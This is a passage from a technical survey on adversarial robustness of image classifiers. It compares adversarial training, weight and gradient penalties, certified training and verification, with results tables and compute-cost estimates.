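The small network had both weight decay and adversarial training, so this comparison doesn't test one against the other. Galloway and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs on ordinary images and then for 200 epochs on images perturbed with seven steps of PGD at 8/255, the same attack Mądry and colleagues used. The two networks also differ in depth, width and training recipe, any of which could explain the crossing curves.

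A second copy of the small network, trained adversarially in the same way but without weight decay, gives a better measure of the penalty's effect. At ordinary attack budgets, below 16/255, l2 weight decay usually added 3 to 6 points of accuracy under attack, with a maximum of 6.8 at 5/255. Above 16/255, the copy without weight decay did better, though its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. The experiment did not measure the effect of replacing adversarial training with weight decay, or of using an l1 weight penalty.

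### Where adversarial training stands now

The best adversarially trained networks have improved greatly since these comparisons. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with 94 layers, each 16 times the standard width. Its training data combined CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with 300 million synthetic ones.

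Network size, extra data and better training recipes all contributed to the rise from 44.04% to 73.71%. Some pairs of entries on the list differ mainly in one of these factors.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe, 2018 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no extra images | 44.04% to 58.04% |
| Extra images | WideResNet-70-16, same paper | 57.14% to 65.87% |
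| Size, PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic images, same paper | 58.50% to 66.10% |

Better training recipes alone added about 14 points on the same architecture. In these pairs, extra data and a larger network each added about 8 points, though the gains may not be additive. Among networks trained without extra or synthetic images, the best on the list reaches 58.09%, almost 16 points below the leader.

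The ranking doesn't list how long each network trained, so the effect of training length can't be separated from the other causes. More passes over the same images would probably not have been enough. Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial training overfits badly, meaning that accuracy under attack improves on the training images but not on new ones. Extra images make longer training more useful, so the benefits of data and training length are probably hard to separate.

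Model size and architecture affect robust accuracy on ImageNet too. Among the public networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues evaluated at 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 34.96%, a Swin-B 56.16% and the larger Swin-L 59.56%. Moving from Swin-B to Swin-L gained 3.4 points, less than the 4.5 points that separate the gradient penalty from adversarial training on Swin-B. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also links the strong ImageNet results of the time to larger models, and the CIFAR-10 records to tens of millions of additional images.

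Adversarial training's lead on the rankings therefore overstates its advantage over a gradient penalty when everything else is equal. It is not known whether penalties would gain as much from synthetic images and very large networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used neither. They found that on misclassified images, the gradient norm was lower in the network trained with a penalty than in the adversarially trained one, so the two methods may respond differently to new data.

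*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only networks that generally have nonzero gradients and that classify without randomness or an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. An ordinary network trained with a gradient penalty meets all three conditions, so the rules would not exclude it.

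### Attacks measured in another norm

The l1 penalty and the adversarial training described so far both prepare a network for l-infinity attacks. Robustness to these attacks also guarantees a little protection against l2 attacks, because no coordinate of a perturbation can be larger than the perturbation's l2 norm. An image that is safe from every l-infinity attack at 8/255 is therefore also safe from every l2 attack with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times as large.

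In practice the protection extends much further. Finlay and Oberman measured the average l2 size of the smallest perturbation that fooled each of their CIFAR-10 networks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity, 2/255 | 93.8% | 0.66 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity, 8/255 | 83.7% | 0.74 |
| Squared l2 gradient penalty, coefficient 0.1 | 92.0% | 0.63 |
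| Squared l2 gradient penalty, coefficient 1 | 79.7% | 0.81 |

The stronger l2 penalty gave the largest distance but lowered clean accuracy considerably. The weaker one did slightly worse on both measures than adversarial training at 2/255, even though the penalty, unlike the adversarial training, matched the norm of the test. The table has no row for the l1 penalty. That penalty should offer some protection too, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the l1 and l2 norms of the gradient tend to rise and fall together.

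On ImageNet, how well robustness transfers to unseen attacks depends on the architecture. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks only against l-infinity attacks and tested them against l1 and l2 attacks as well. Many vision transformers begin by cutting the image into patches and processing each with a single layer. Replacing this step with several small convolutions improved robustness to all three types of attack. Combined with changes to the training scheme, it helped more against l1 and l2 attacks than against the l-infinity attacks used in training.

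Transfer is less reliable when the attacker changes a few values by a large amount. Galloway and colleagues swapped randomly chosen colour values within CIFAR-10 images. With 26% of them swapped, their small network with weight decay classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 15.4% for an undefended network of the same design. But random swaps test tolerance of noise more than resistance to an adversary, and the small network's advantage nearly vanished against an attack that chose which values to change. Allowed to alter up to 1% of the values in each of 100 images, that attack succeeded in 26.9% of attempts on the small network and 28.4% on the network of Mądry and colleagues.

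The results for random changes also vary with the type of change. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog added, while three networks adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog changes the contrast of the whole image by far more than the training budget. But adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. Zhang and colleagues found that it usually beat methods designed specifically for randomness when the random perturbations were small and within a fixed budget.

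A defender who expects attacks in several norms can train a network against more than one of them. *Generalist++* (2025) compares methods of this kind, including one that averages the losses from different attacks. It scores each network by the average of its AutoAttack accuracies for l-infinity and l2, and calls this "union robustness". This average can overstate robustness against an attacker who can choose either norm. For example, a network that withstands l-infinity attacks on 40% of images and l2 attacks on 60% scores 50%, but it withstands both on at most 40%.

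## Certified accuracy: what l1 penalties add to adversarial and certified training

A verifier can prove a network's predictions robust, but on an adversarially trained network it usually runs out of time. An l1 weight penalty can help even if it doesn't improve accuracy under attack, because it makes the network easier to analyse. In one experiment on handwritten digits, it raised certified accuracy from 19% to 82%. When training already aims at provable robustness, the penalty adds less than one percentage point.

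### How a verifier proves robustness

If no ReLU switched on or off within the allowed region, the formula for linear classifiers would give the exact worst case. The exact worst case is hard to compute because some ReLUs are on for some allowed perturbations and off for others.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, used an exact verifier that handles them as follows:

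1. Compute a lower and an upper limit on the input to each ReLU, valid for every allowed perturbation.
2. If the lower limit is at least zero, the ReLU is always on, so replace it with a function that passes its input through unchanged. If the upper limit is at most zero, the ReLU is always off, so replace it with zero.
3. Treat every other ReLU as undecided, with one case for on and one for off.
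4. Search the combinations of cases for the perturbation that reduces the correct class's lead over a rival the most. Within one combination the whole problem is linear, and standard software can solve it.
5. If the lowest possible lead is positive, the prediction is robust. If it is negative, the search has found an adversarial example.

Ten undecided ReLUs give 1,024 combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The software can discard many combinations at once when a quick bound shows that none of them contains an adversarial example, but the running time can still grow exponentially. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them undecided, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all undecided.

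Researchers therefore set a time limit for each image. Xiao and colleagues mostly used 120 seconds, and more recent studies allow 600 to 1,000. The limit makes certified accuracy depend on how easy a network is to analyse as well as how robust it is.

Adversarial training improves robustness, but it doesn't directly tighten the limits in step 1. In the adversarially trained digit classifier of Xiao and colleagues, an average of 1,518 ReLUs per image were undecided. Dense weights made verification even harder because they bring more variables into the linear problems in step 4. Adversarial training tends to make weights sparser, as the linear formula would suggest, but Xiao and colleagues found that this was not enough for efficient verification.

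### Interval bounds and the l1 norms of the rows

Interval bound propagation can supply the limits in step 1, as the earlier two-input network shows. Its hidden units are *h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which are also the scores for classes A and B. At the input (1, 0.2), with a budget of 0.1, the calculation goes like this:

1. *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
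2. 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 and at most 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1.
3. *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1.0 and at most 1.4.
4. Both intervals are above zero, so both ReLUs are always on and leave the intervals unchanged.
5. Class A leads class B by at least 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, which proves the prediction robust.

The two intervals extend 0.3 and 0.2 to either side of their centres. These half-widths are the budget times the l1 norms of the two rows of weights, which are 3 and 2. Melis and colleagues give the rule for any layer: if the vector *r* holds the half-widths of the layer's inputs, the half-widths of its weighted sums are

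$$r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where |*W*| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. In the first layer every entry of *r* equals *ε*, so each half-width is exactly *ε* times the l1 norm of its row. In later layers, each row adds up the half-widths from the layer before, multiplied by its absolute weights.

For the two-input network, interval bounds guarantee a lead of 0.6 − 5*ε*, which certifies any budget below 0.12. This limit is higher than the 0.1 from the product of row norms because interval bounds use each unit's own row norm. It is still below the true radius of 0.2 because interval bounds treat the two units as independent.

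This error builds up with depth. In one of the digit classifiers that Xiao and colleagues trained, simple interval bounds overestimated the number of undecided ReLUs by 2% in the second layer and by 120% in the third.

An l1 penalty acts directly on the interval widths. In a fully connected first layer, the half-widths of all the units add up to *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, which the penalty reduces. Interval bounds use every row, unlike the product of row norms, so they also tighten when smaller rows shrink.

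Narrower intervals also leave fewer ReLUs undecided. Suppose a first-layer unit has a weighted sum of 0.2 and a row norm of 3. With a budget of 0.1, its interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5, so its ReLU is undecided. If the penalty halves the norm by removing weights that contribute little to the sum, the interval becomes 0.05 to 0.35, and the ReLU is always on. If the unit has no bias, halving every weight would not help, because the sum would halve as well.

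### Adding the penalty to adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits against PGD attacks with a budget of 0.1. They then added other measures one at a time, so each row of the table includes the measures from all the rows above it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Undecided ReLUs | Solving time per image |
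|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + l1 penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 s |
| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 s |
| + removal of rarely needed ReLUs | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + penalty on undecided ReLUs | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The l1 penalty raised certified accuracy by 63 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.17 points. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, so the penalty seems to have made existing robustness provable rather than adding to it. The penalty's coefficient was 0.00002, the largest value that did not hurt clean accuracy.

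The first row is not strictly comparable with the others. Verification was so slow that Xiao and colleagues tested only the first 100 images, against 10,000 for the other rows, and allowed an hour per image instead of two minutes. Because only 100 images were tested and 19 succeeded, the rate for the full test set could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. The longer limit favours the network without the penalty, so equal limits would probably have widened the gap. The solving times are harder to compare, since an image that runs out of time counts as 3,600 seconds in the first row's average but only 120 in the second's.

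These times also leave out the first stage of verification, in which the software computes the limits and sets up the problem. That stage took 651 seconds per image without the l1 penalty, 79 seconds with it, and 19 seconds after tiny weights were removed.

Setting every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero left the number of undecided ReLUs almost unchanged, yet it halved the solving time and raised certified accuracy by 7 points. Sparse weights therefore help the verifier directly, as well as by narrowing the intervals. An l1 penalty pushes many weights close to zero, so this step can remove more of them.

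The measure in the last row is a penalty designed for verification. For each ReLU with lower limit *l* and upper limit *u*, it adds

$$-\tanh(1+l\,u)$$

to the training cost, multiplied by a coefficient. The product *lu* is negative when the ReLU is undecided, which makes the term larger, so training tries to move both limits to the same side of zero. In the resulting network the verifier proved 94.33% of the test images robust and found adversarial examples for, or the network misclassified, all but 94.38%. This pins down the true robust accuracy to within 0.05 points. PGD had put it at 95.13%, so the attack missed adversarial examples on fewer than 1% of the images.

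On CIFAR-10, the l1 penalty and the two pruning steps gave a certified accuracy of 45.5% at 2/255 but only 7.1% at 8/255, although the 8/255 network classified 31.3% of images correctly under PGD. Adding the penalty on undecided ReLUs raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 7.1% to 20.3% but cut clean accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%. Xiao and colleagues did not report a CIFAR-10 network trained without the l1 penalty, so we don't know how much it contributed to these results.

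### Training on attacks and interval bounds together

IBP training is the simplest form of certified training for deep networks. Each step uses interval bounds to find the correct class's lowest possible lead over each rival class, then computes the cross-entropy from those leads.

For a two-class linear model, interval bounds are exact, so IBP training is the same as adversarial training, with *ε*‖*w*‖₁ inside the loss. In a deep network, the IBP loss depends on the absolute values of the weights in every layer, so it already discourages the large row norms that an l1 penalty would reduce, most strongly where they could let a perturbation change a prediction.

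IBP training lowers clean accuracy considerably. Tighter bounds might seem the obvious remedy, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest bounds have worked best in training because they give a smoother loss. Recent methods therefore keep the interval bounds and combine them with an attack:

- MTL-IBP computes one loss from the attacked image and another from the interval bounds, and takes a weighted average.
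- CC-IBP averages the leads from the two calculations first and then computes a single loss.
- SABR uses PGD to find a harmful perturbation, and computes interval bounds only for a small box near it instead of the whole allowed region.

In the two-input network with a budget of 0.15, the worst attack leaves class A ahead by 0.15, which gives a loss of 0.621. Interval bounds allow class A to fall behind by 0.15, which gives a loss of 0.771. MTL-IBP's loss is 0.696 if it weights the two losses equally and 0.622 if it gives the interval loss a weight of 1%. SABR with a box one-tenth as wide as the allowed region gives class A a lead of 0.12 and a loss of 0.635.

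These mixtures are not guaranteed to upper-bound the worst-case loss, so proving robustness requires running a verifier on the trained network, even when the training loss is low.

Mao and colleagues compared such methods on one seven-layer convolutional network with more than 10 million weights, tuning each method separately. For CIFAR-10, they gave the interval loss in MTL-IBP a weight of 1% at a budget of 2/255 and 50% at 8/255. The table shows their results at both budgets. EDAC is a refined form of adversarial training.

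| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | almost 0 | 78.71% | 35.93% | almost 0 |
| EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | almost 0 | 78.95% | 42.48% | almost 0 |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
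| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the MTL-IBP network is between 64.41% and 67.69%. The PGD network may well be more robust, with a robust accuracy of up to 72.41%, but nobody can prove it. The MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is also about 10 points lower.

At 8/255, clean accuracy falls by about 24 points, and mixing in attacks adds almost nothing to the certified accuracy of plain IBP training. SABR and MTL-IBP slightly outperform PGD training under attack, but this PGD network is a weak baseline. EDAC scores 42.48% on the same architecture. De Palma's PGD network, which trained for only 30 epochs instead of 240, scores 41.62%.

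### What "almost nothing certified" means

The "almost 0" in the table comes from a test on only the first ten images. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of them. They had good reason to stop there, because 7,241 of the 10,000 test images survived the attack on the PGD network at 2/255, and verifying them at 1,000 seconds each would have taken 84 days. But ten failures in a row would not be surprising even if the verifier could certify 20% of the images.

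De Palma gives more reliable figures for similar networks, based on the first 500 test images with up to 600 seconds of verification per image. The verifier certified 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it certified 17.4%, about half of the network's 34.17% accuracy under attack. Mao and colleagues also list certified accuracy as almost 0 for a PGD network on TinyImageNet, but they tested only ten images, so the true figure may be sizeable.

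The adversarially trained networks in both studies already had an l1 penalty. At 2/255, the PGD network of Mao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00002, the same as in the digit experiment of Xiao and colleagues. This was enough to make a small digit classifier provable, but not a much larger network for colour photographs. A stronger penalty might have raised certified accuracy, but Mao and colleagues use the penalty to reduce overfitting, and De Palma chose the coefficients for these networks based on how well they worked for training other networks.

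The networks trained with mixed losses need a powerful verifier too. Mao and colleagues show this for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by comparing interval bounds alone with a full verifier, which also splits undecided ReLUs into cases.

| Training | Certified by interval bounds alone | Certified by the full verifier | Time to verify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 55.99% | 36 hours |
| SABR | 12.12% | 63.61% | 44 hours |
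| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 64.41% | 75 hours |

The times are for a single graphics processor. Training that puts little weight on interval bounds produces a network with wider intervals, so the verifier has to split more cases. This is possible because few ReLUs remain undecided. In the MTL-IBP network, interval bounds leave an average of 3.4% of ReLUs undecided, and sampling suggests that at least 1.5% actually switch. At 8/255, where the interval loss has much more weight, verifying the MTL-IBP network took about 16 hours.

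### The l1 penalty's own contribution to certified training

Mao and colleagues also trained IBP networks with different l1 coefficients, which isolates the effect of the penalty. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | l1 coefficient | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 67.81% | 55.45% |
| 2/255 | 0.000001 | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | 0.000002 | 66.15% | 55.01% |
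| 2/255 | 0.000005 | 65.41% | 54.11% |
| 8/255 | 0 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | 0.000001 | 48.31% | 34.36% |

At 2/255, the best coefficient added 0.54 points of certified accuracy, and one five times as large reduced it by 1.34. The gain may be due to chance, since certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.68 points when Mao and colleagues repeated IBP training from three random starting points. De Palma notes that researchers in this field usually tune on the same images they report results for, which also makes the best of several settings look better than it is.

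At 8/255, the smallest l1 coefficient that Mao and colleagues tried lowered certified accuracy by 0.92 points, more than three times the standard deviation between runs. They chose a coefficient of zero for every certified method at this budget. Their measurements of the networks suggest that training for a larger budget already restricts the network strongly, because it forces the weights into a form where interval bounds are closer to the true limits. Adding a penalty may hurt because it leaves the network even less freedom to fit the data.

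The clearest benefit was on TinyImageNet at a perturbation budget of 1/255, where certified accuracy rose from 19.04% to about 19.8% with each of the three coefficients tested. The standard deviation was only 0.19 points. Clean accuracy also rose, from 25.68% to as much as 26.77%, which suggests that the penalty reduced overfitting. On MNIST, the best coefficient raised certified accuracy by 0.05 points at a budget of 0.1 and by 0.26 points at a budget of 0.3.

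Across these five tests, adding an l1 penalty to IBP training raised certified accuracy by between 0 and 0.8 points. Changing the loss from IBP to MTL-IBP raised it by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The penalty's 63-point gain in the digit experiment came when nothing else in the training kept the intervals narrow. A loss that contains interval bounds already keeps them narrow, so the penalty adds little.

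None of the methods in this comparison penalises the input gradient. A small gradient at the training images does not by itself limit how many ReLUs are undecided, so a network with a gradient penalty could be as hard to verify as an adversarially trained one.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Verifiers can certify few of the correct predictions that adversarially trained networks make, but these networks can help train others through distillation. In distillation, a student network learns partly from the outputs or internal values of a trained teacher network. Two papers from 2026 use an adversarially trained teacher and a student with the same architecture.

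De Palma trains a student network to match a teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. The training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the distance between the student's features and the teacher's features for the clean image. For the student, the penalty uses a mixture of the features' values on an attacked image and their interval bounds, in the same proportions as in the CC-IBP loss. This is meant to preserve the teacher's useful features in the student while the interval bounds keep the student's robustness provable. De Palma calls the method CC-Dist and compares it with plain CC-IBP over six training runs.

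| Data and budget | Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |

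At the two smaller budgets, every improvement exceeds the uncertainty between runs, but at 8/255 only the gain in clean accuracy does. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this budget.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, matches class probabilities instead. It keeps the interval loss in MTL-IBP but replaces the attack loss with a measure of how much the student's probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the clean image. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reaches certified accuracies of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, with clean accuracies of 79.21% and 53.69%. Its certified accuracies are the highest for ReLU networks in their comparison. SortNet, the network with sorted values and a Lipschitz constant of 1, is well ahead at 8/255 with 40.39%.

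The improvement may occur because the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the correct class's lead. With ordinary labels, a larger lead always lowers cross-entropy, so training keeps increasing it. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 90% and a rival 3%, the best lead for the student is ln(0.90/0.03), or about 3.4. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the training objective smoother.

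The teacher's robustness matters only a little. At 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with one trained only on clean images lowered the student's certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%.

The two distillation methods are hard to rank. When Melis and colleagues trained both in the same software with the same settings, CC-Dist reached 59.80% at 2/255, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. But they had tuned those settings for AD-CERT, and De Palma's CC-Dist networks average 64.43%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning and a different teacher might reduce the gap.

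The l1 penalty has the same small role in both papers as in the earlier methods. Both use a coefficient of 0.000003 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and neither distillation method uses any penalty on the student at 8/255.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Certified training methods have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight of the interval loss. A method can therefore seem better just because its developers chose a different balance. At 2/255, CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy and AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy.

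Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that researchers should compare the whole curve of best available trade-offs for each method. They find these curves with an automated search that varies all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the training phases, the training budget and the l1 coefficient. Fully verifying every candidate would take too long, so the search uses a faster certificate to choose which settings to try next.

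This search often found settings that beat published results on both clean and certified accuracy, so earlier researchers had probably not tuned their methods enough. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent progress is smaller than it had seemed, especially at larger budgets. No method is best everywhere. SABR generally does better when clean accuracy has priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does.

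The earlier benchmark by Mao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In published results on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the best recent methods led IBP training by 0.52 points. That lead shrank to 0.15 points after Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that the settings interact in complicated ways. This limits what we can conclude from the l1 tests above, because they vary the coefficient only for plain IBP training. A penalty that hurts at one weight of the interval loss might help at a lower weight, where the loss does less to keep the intervals narrow.

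## The cost of training, tuning and checking

Training with an l1 penalty doesn't require an attack at each step, but it doesn't always take less compute than adversarial training. A weight penalty adds almost no compute to ordinary training. A gradient penalty takes less compute than adversarial training with several attack steps, but more than adversarial training with one.

### Passes through the network

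Most of the time in a training step goes on passes through the network. A forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass computes gradients, so ordinary training needs two passes per batch. PGD with *k* steps needs a forward and a backward pass for each step, then another pair to update the weights:

$$\text{passes per batch}=2(k+1).$$

This gives 4 passes for one step, 8 for three and 22 for ten.

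A weight penalty sums the absolute values of the weights once per batch. A forward pass uses each weight at least once for every image, so the sum adds negligible computation and the total stays at about two passes.

A gradient penalty needs more passes than ordinary training, because double backpropagation differentiates through the first forward and backward pass. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes in total. They also timed three of the methods on Swin-B, using eight GPUs. The predicted times in the table are the measured time for ordinary training, scaled up in proportion to the number of passes.

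| Training | Passes per batch | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | – | 0.75 s |
| Weight penalty | about 2 | 0.75 s | – |
| Adversarial, one step | 4 | 1.50 s | – |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.87 s | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | 8 | 3.00 s | 2.94 s |
| Adversarial, PGD-10 | 22 | 8.24 s | – |

Both predictions that can be checked are within 2% of the measured time. If the timed batches held 512 images, as in the adversarial training recipe, 100 epochs on ImageNet would take about 2.2 days for ordinary training, 5.4 for the gradient penalty and 8.5 for PGD-3. The penalty would save about three days per run compared with PGD-3, but with 4.5 points less accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

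The time saved depends heavily on how many steps the adversarial baseline takes. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman compared their gradient penalty with seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 2.1 hours, the penalty 5.2 hours and adversarial training between 10.8 and 12.1 hours. The penalty took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, as expected from five passes instead of two. Adversarial training uses 16 passes but took less than eight times as long, perhaps because an attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights and can skip part of the backward pass.

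Their finite-difference version also uses five passes by this count, but all five are ordinary. They found it roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks and 10% faster on MNIST networks. On ImageNet, training with an l2 gradient penalty took about 33 hours on four GPUs, compared with 20 for ordinary training. They did not run adversarial training for comparison because it would have taken too long. They believed that double backpropagation did not scale to large networks, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used it for their ImageNet transformers.

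### Why one-step adversarial training can collapse

One-step adversarial training takes the least compute of any form of adversarial training, and needs one pass fewer than a gradient penalty. With the finite-difference formula, the penalty needs weight gradients for the loss at both the original image and the shifted one, whereas FGSM training needs them only for the shifted one.

The weakness of FGSM training is that the network can learn to be safe exactly where the single step lands. Suppose that the margin along one direction is

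$$m(t)=1-8t(1-t),$$

where *t* is the share of the budget used, from −1 to 1. At the clean image, *t* = 0 and the margin is 1. The margin falls as *t* rises from 0, so FGSM moves all the way to *t* = 1, where the margin is 1 again. The attack seems harmless, but halfway there the margin is −1. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget gets a margin of −0.5 after one step and −1 after two.

FGSM training uses the loss only at *t* = 1, so it doesn't penalize the dip. Once the network's loss starts to curve this way, its accuracy under FGSM can keep rising while its accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The training loss doesn't reveal it, so anyone using the method has to test the network with a multi-step attack during training.

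The collapse can come late. The one-step Swin-B that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained was still robust at about epoch 43 of 100, when its accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 0.8 points below that of the network with the gradient penalty. If training could reliably stop before the collapse, the one-step method would be a serious competitor to the penalty.

*Fast is better than free*, a 2020 paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter, offers a well-known remedy. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* summarises it as starting FGSM from a random point within the budget and raising and lowering the learning rate during training. In the example above, a full-size step from a random start lands in the misclassified region about 35% of the time, so the dip now raises the training loss. However, the Swin-B run used random starts and still collapsed. Rodríguez-Muñoz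 and colleagues note that Wong and colleagues had seen the same failure in longer training.

Other remedies penalise the bending itself:

- One penalises gradients that point in different directions at different places within the budget. In the example, the slope is −8 at the clean image and +8 at *t* = 1, so the penalty would be large. But it depends on gradients, so training it exactly requires double backpropagation, which gives back some of the time saved.
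- Another penalises the linearity error, the measure that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used to compare their transformers. It needs only the loss at three points, so ordinary backpropagation is enough, though the additional passes still take time.

Adversarial training can also keep several attack steps but use less computation for each. One approach carries the perturbation over from one weight update to the next, so a single backward pass serves both the attack and the update. Another confines the attack's inner loop to the first layer.

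*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients* (2026) presents a low-rank method that finds sensitive directions without any input gradients. It uses the network's weights and the pattern of active ReLUs, which the forward pass already supplies. On MNIST, the penalty takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. The method matches three-step adversarial training for l2 perturbations of up to 2% of the image's own l2 norm, but does worse for larger ones. The experiments cover only MNIST, so the method's value for larger images is unknown.

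### Solvers for linear models

Training a linear model for robustness doesn't require an attack, because the worst-case loss has a closed form. But the l1 norm has kinks where weights are zero, and these slow down gradient descent. After *k* iterations the guaranteed error is proportional to 1/√*k*, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations.

Ribeiro and colleagues remove the kinks from adversarial logistic regression by introducing a new variable *t* to stand for the l1 norm:

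$$\min_{w,t}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m_i+\epsilon t}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge\|w\|_1 .$$

The loss rises with *t*, so the best *t* is the smallest one the constraint allows, and the problem has the same solution as before. The loss is now smooth, and only the constraint has corners. Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint.

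Suppose a step leads to *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *t* = 1, which breaks the constraint because the l1 norm is 3.5. The projection shrinks every weight by the same amount, stopping at zero, and raises *t* by that amount until *t* equals the norm. Here the amount is 2/3, which gives *t* = 1.67 and *w* = (1.33, −0.33, 0), with the third weight exactly zero.

With this method, the guaranteed error after *k* iterations is proportional to 1/*k*. Adding momentum, which reuses part of the previous step, improves this to 1/*k*², so cutting the guaranteed error tenfold takes only about three times as many iterations.

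Regression needs a different method, because its squared worst-case residual doesn't become smooth in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues turn it into a series of ridge regressions, using the fact that the square of a sum of positive numbers can be written as

$$(a_1+a_2+\dots)^2=\min_{\eta}\Big(\frac{a_1^2}{\eta_1}+\frac{a_2^2}{\eta_2}+\dots\Big),$$

where the shares *η* are positive and add up to 1. The best share for each number is its fraction of the sum. In the earlier example with a residual of 2 and an attack that adds 0.3, the shares are 0.87 and 0.13. The two terms are then 4.6 and 0.69, which add up to 2.3², or 5.29.

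The solver repeats two steps:

1. Hold the shares fixed. The cost is then a weighted ridge regression, which has an exact solution.
2. Recompute the shares from the new residuals and coefficients.

A coefficient that shrinks gets a smaller share, which increases its penalty in the next round and pushes it further towards zero. For large problems, Ribeiro and colleagues solve each ridge regression only approximately, using the standard conjugate gradient method. In one test this reached an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in 100 iterations, while gradient descent on the original objective was still at 10⁻⁶ after 10,000.

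The alternative is a general convex solver, which doesn't exploit the special structure of adversarial training. CVXPY, a Python package, translates the problem into a standard form and passes it to such a solver. The table gives running times in seconds for CVXPY with its default solver, CVXPY with the commercial solver MOSEK, and the tailored method.

| Number of coefficients | CVXPY, default | CVXPY, MOSEK | Tailored solver |
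|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
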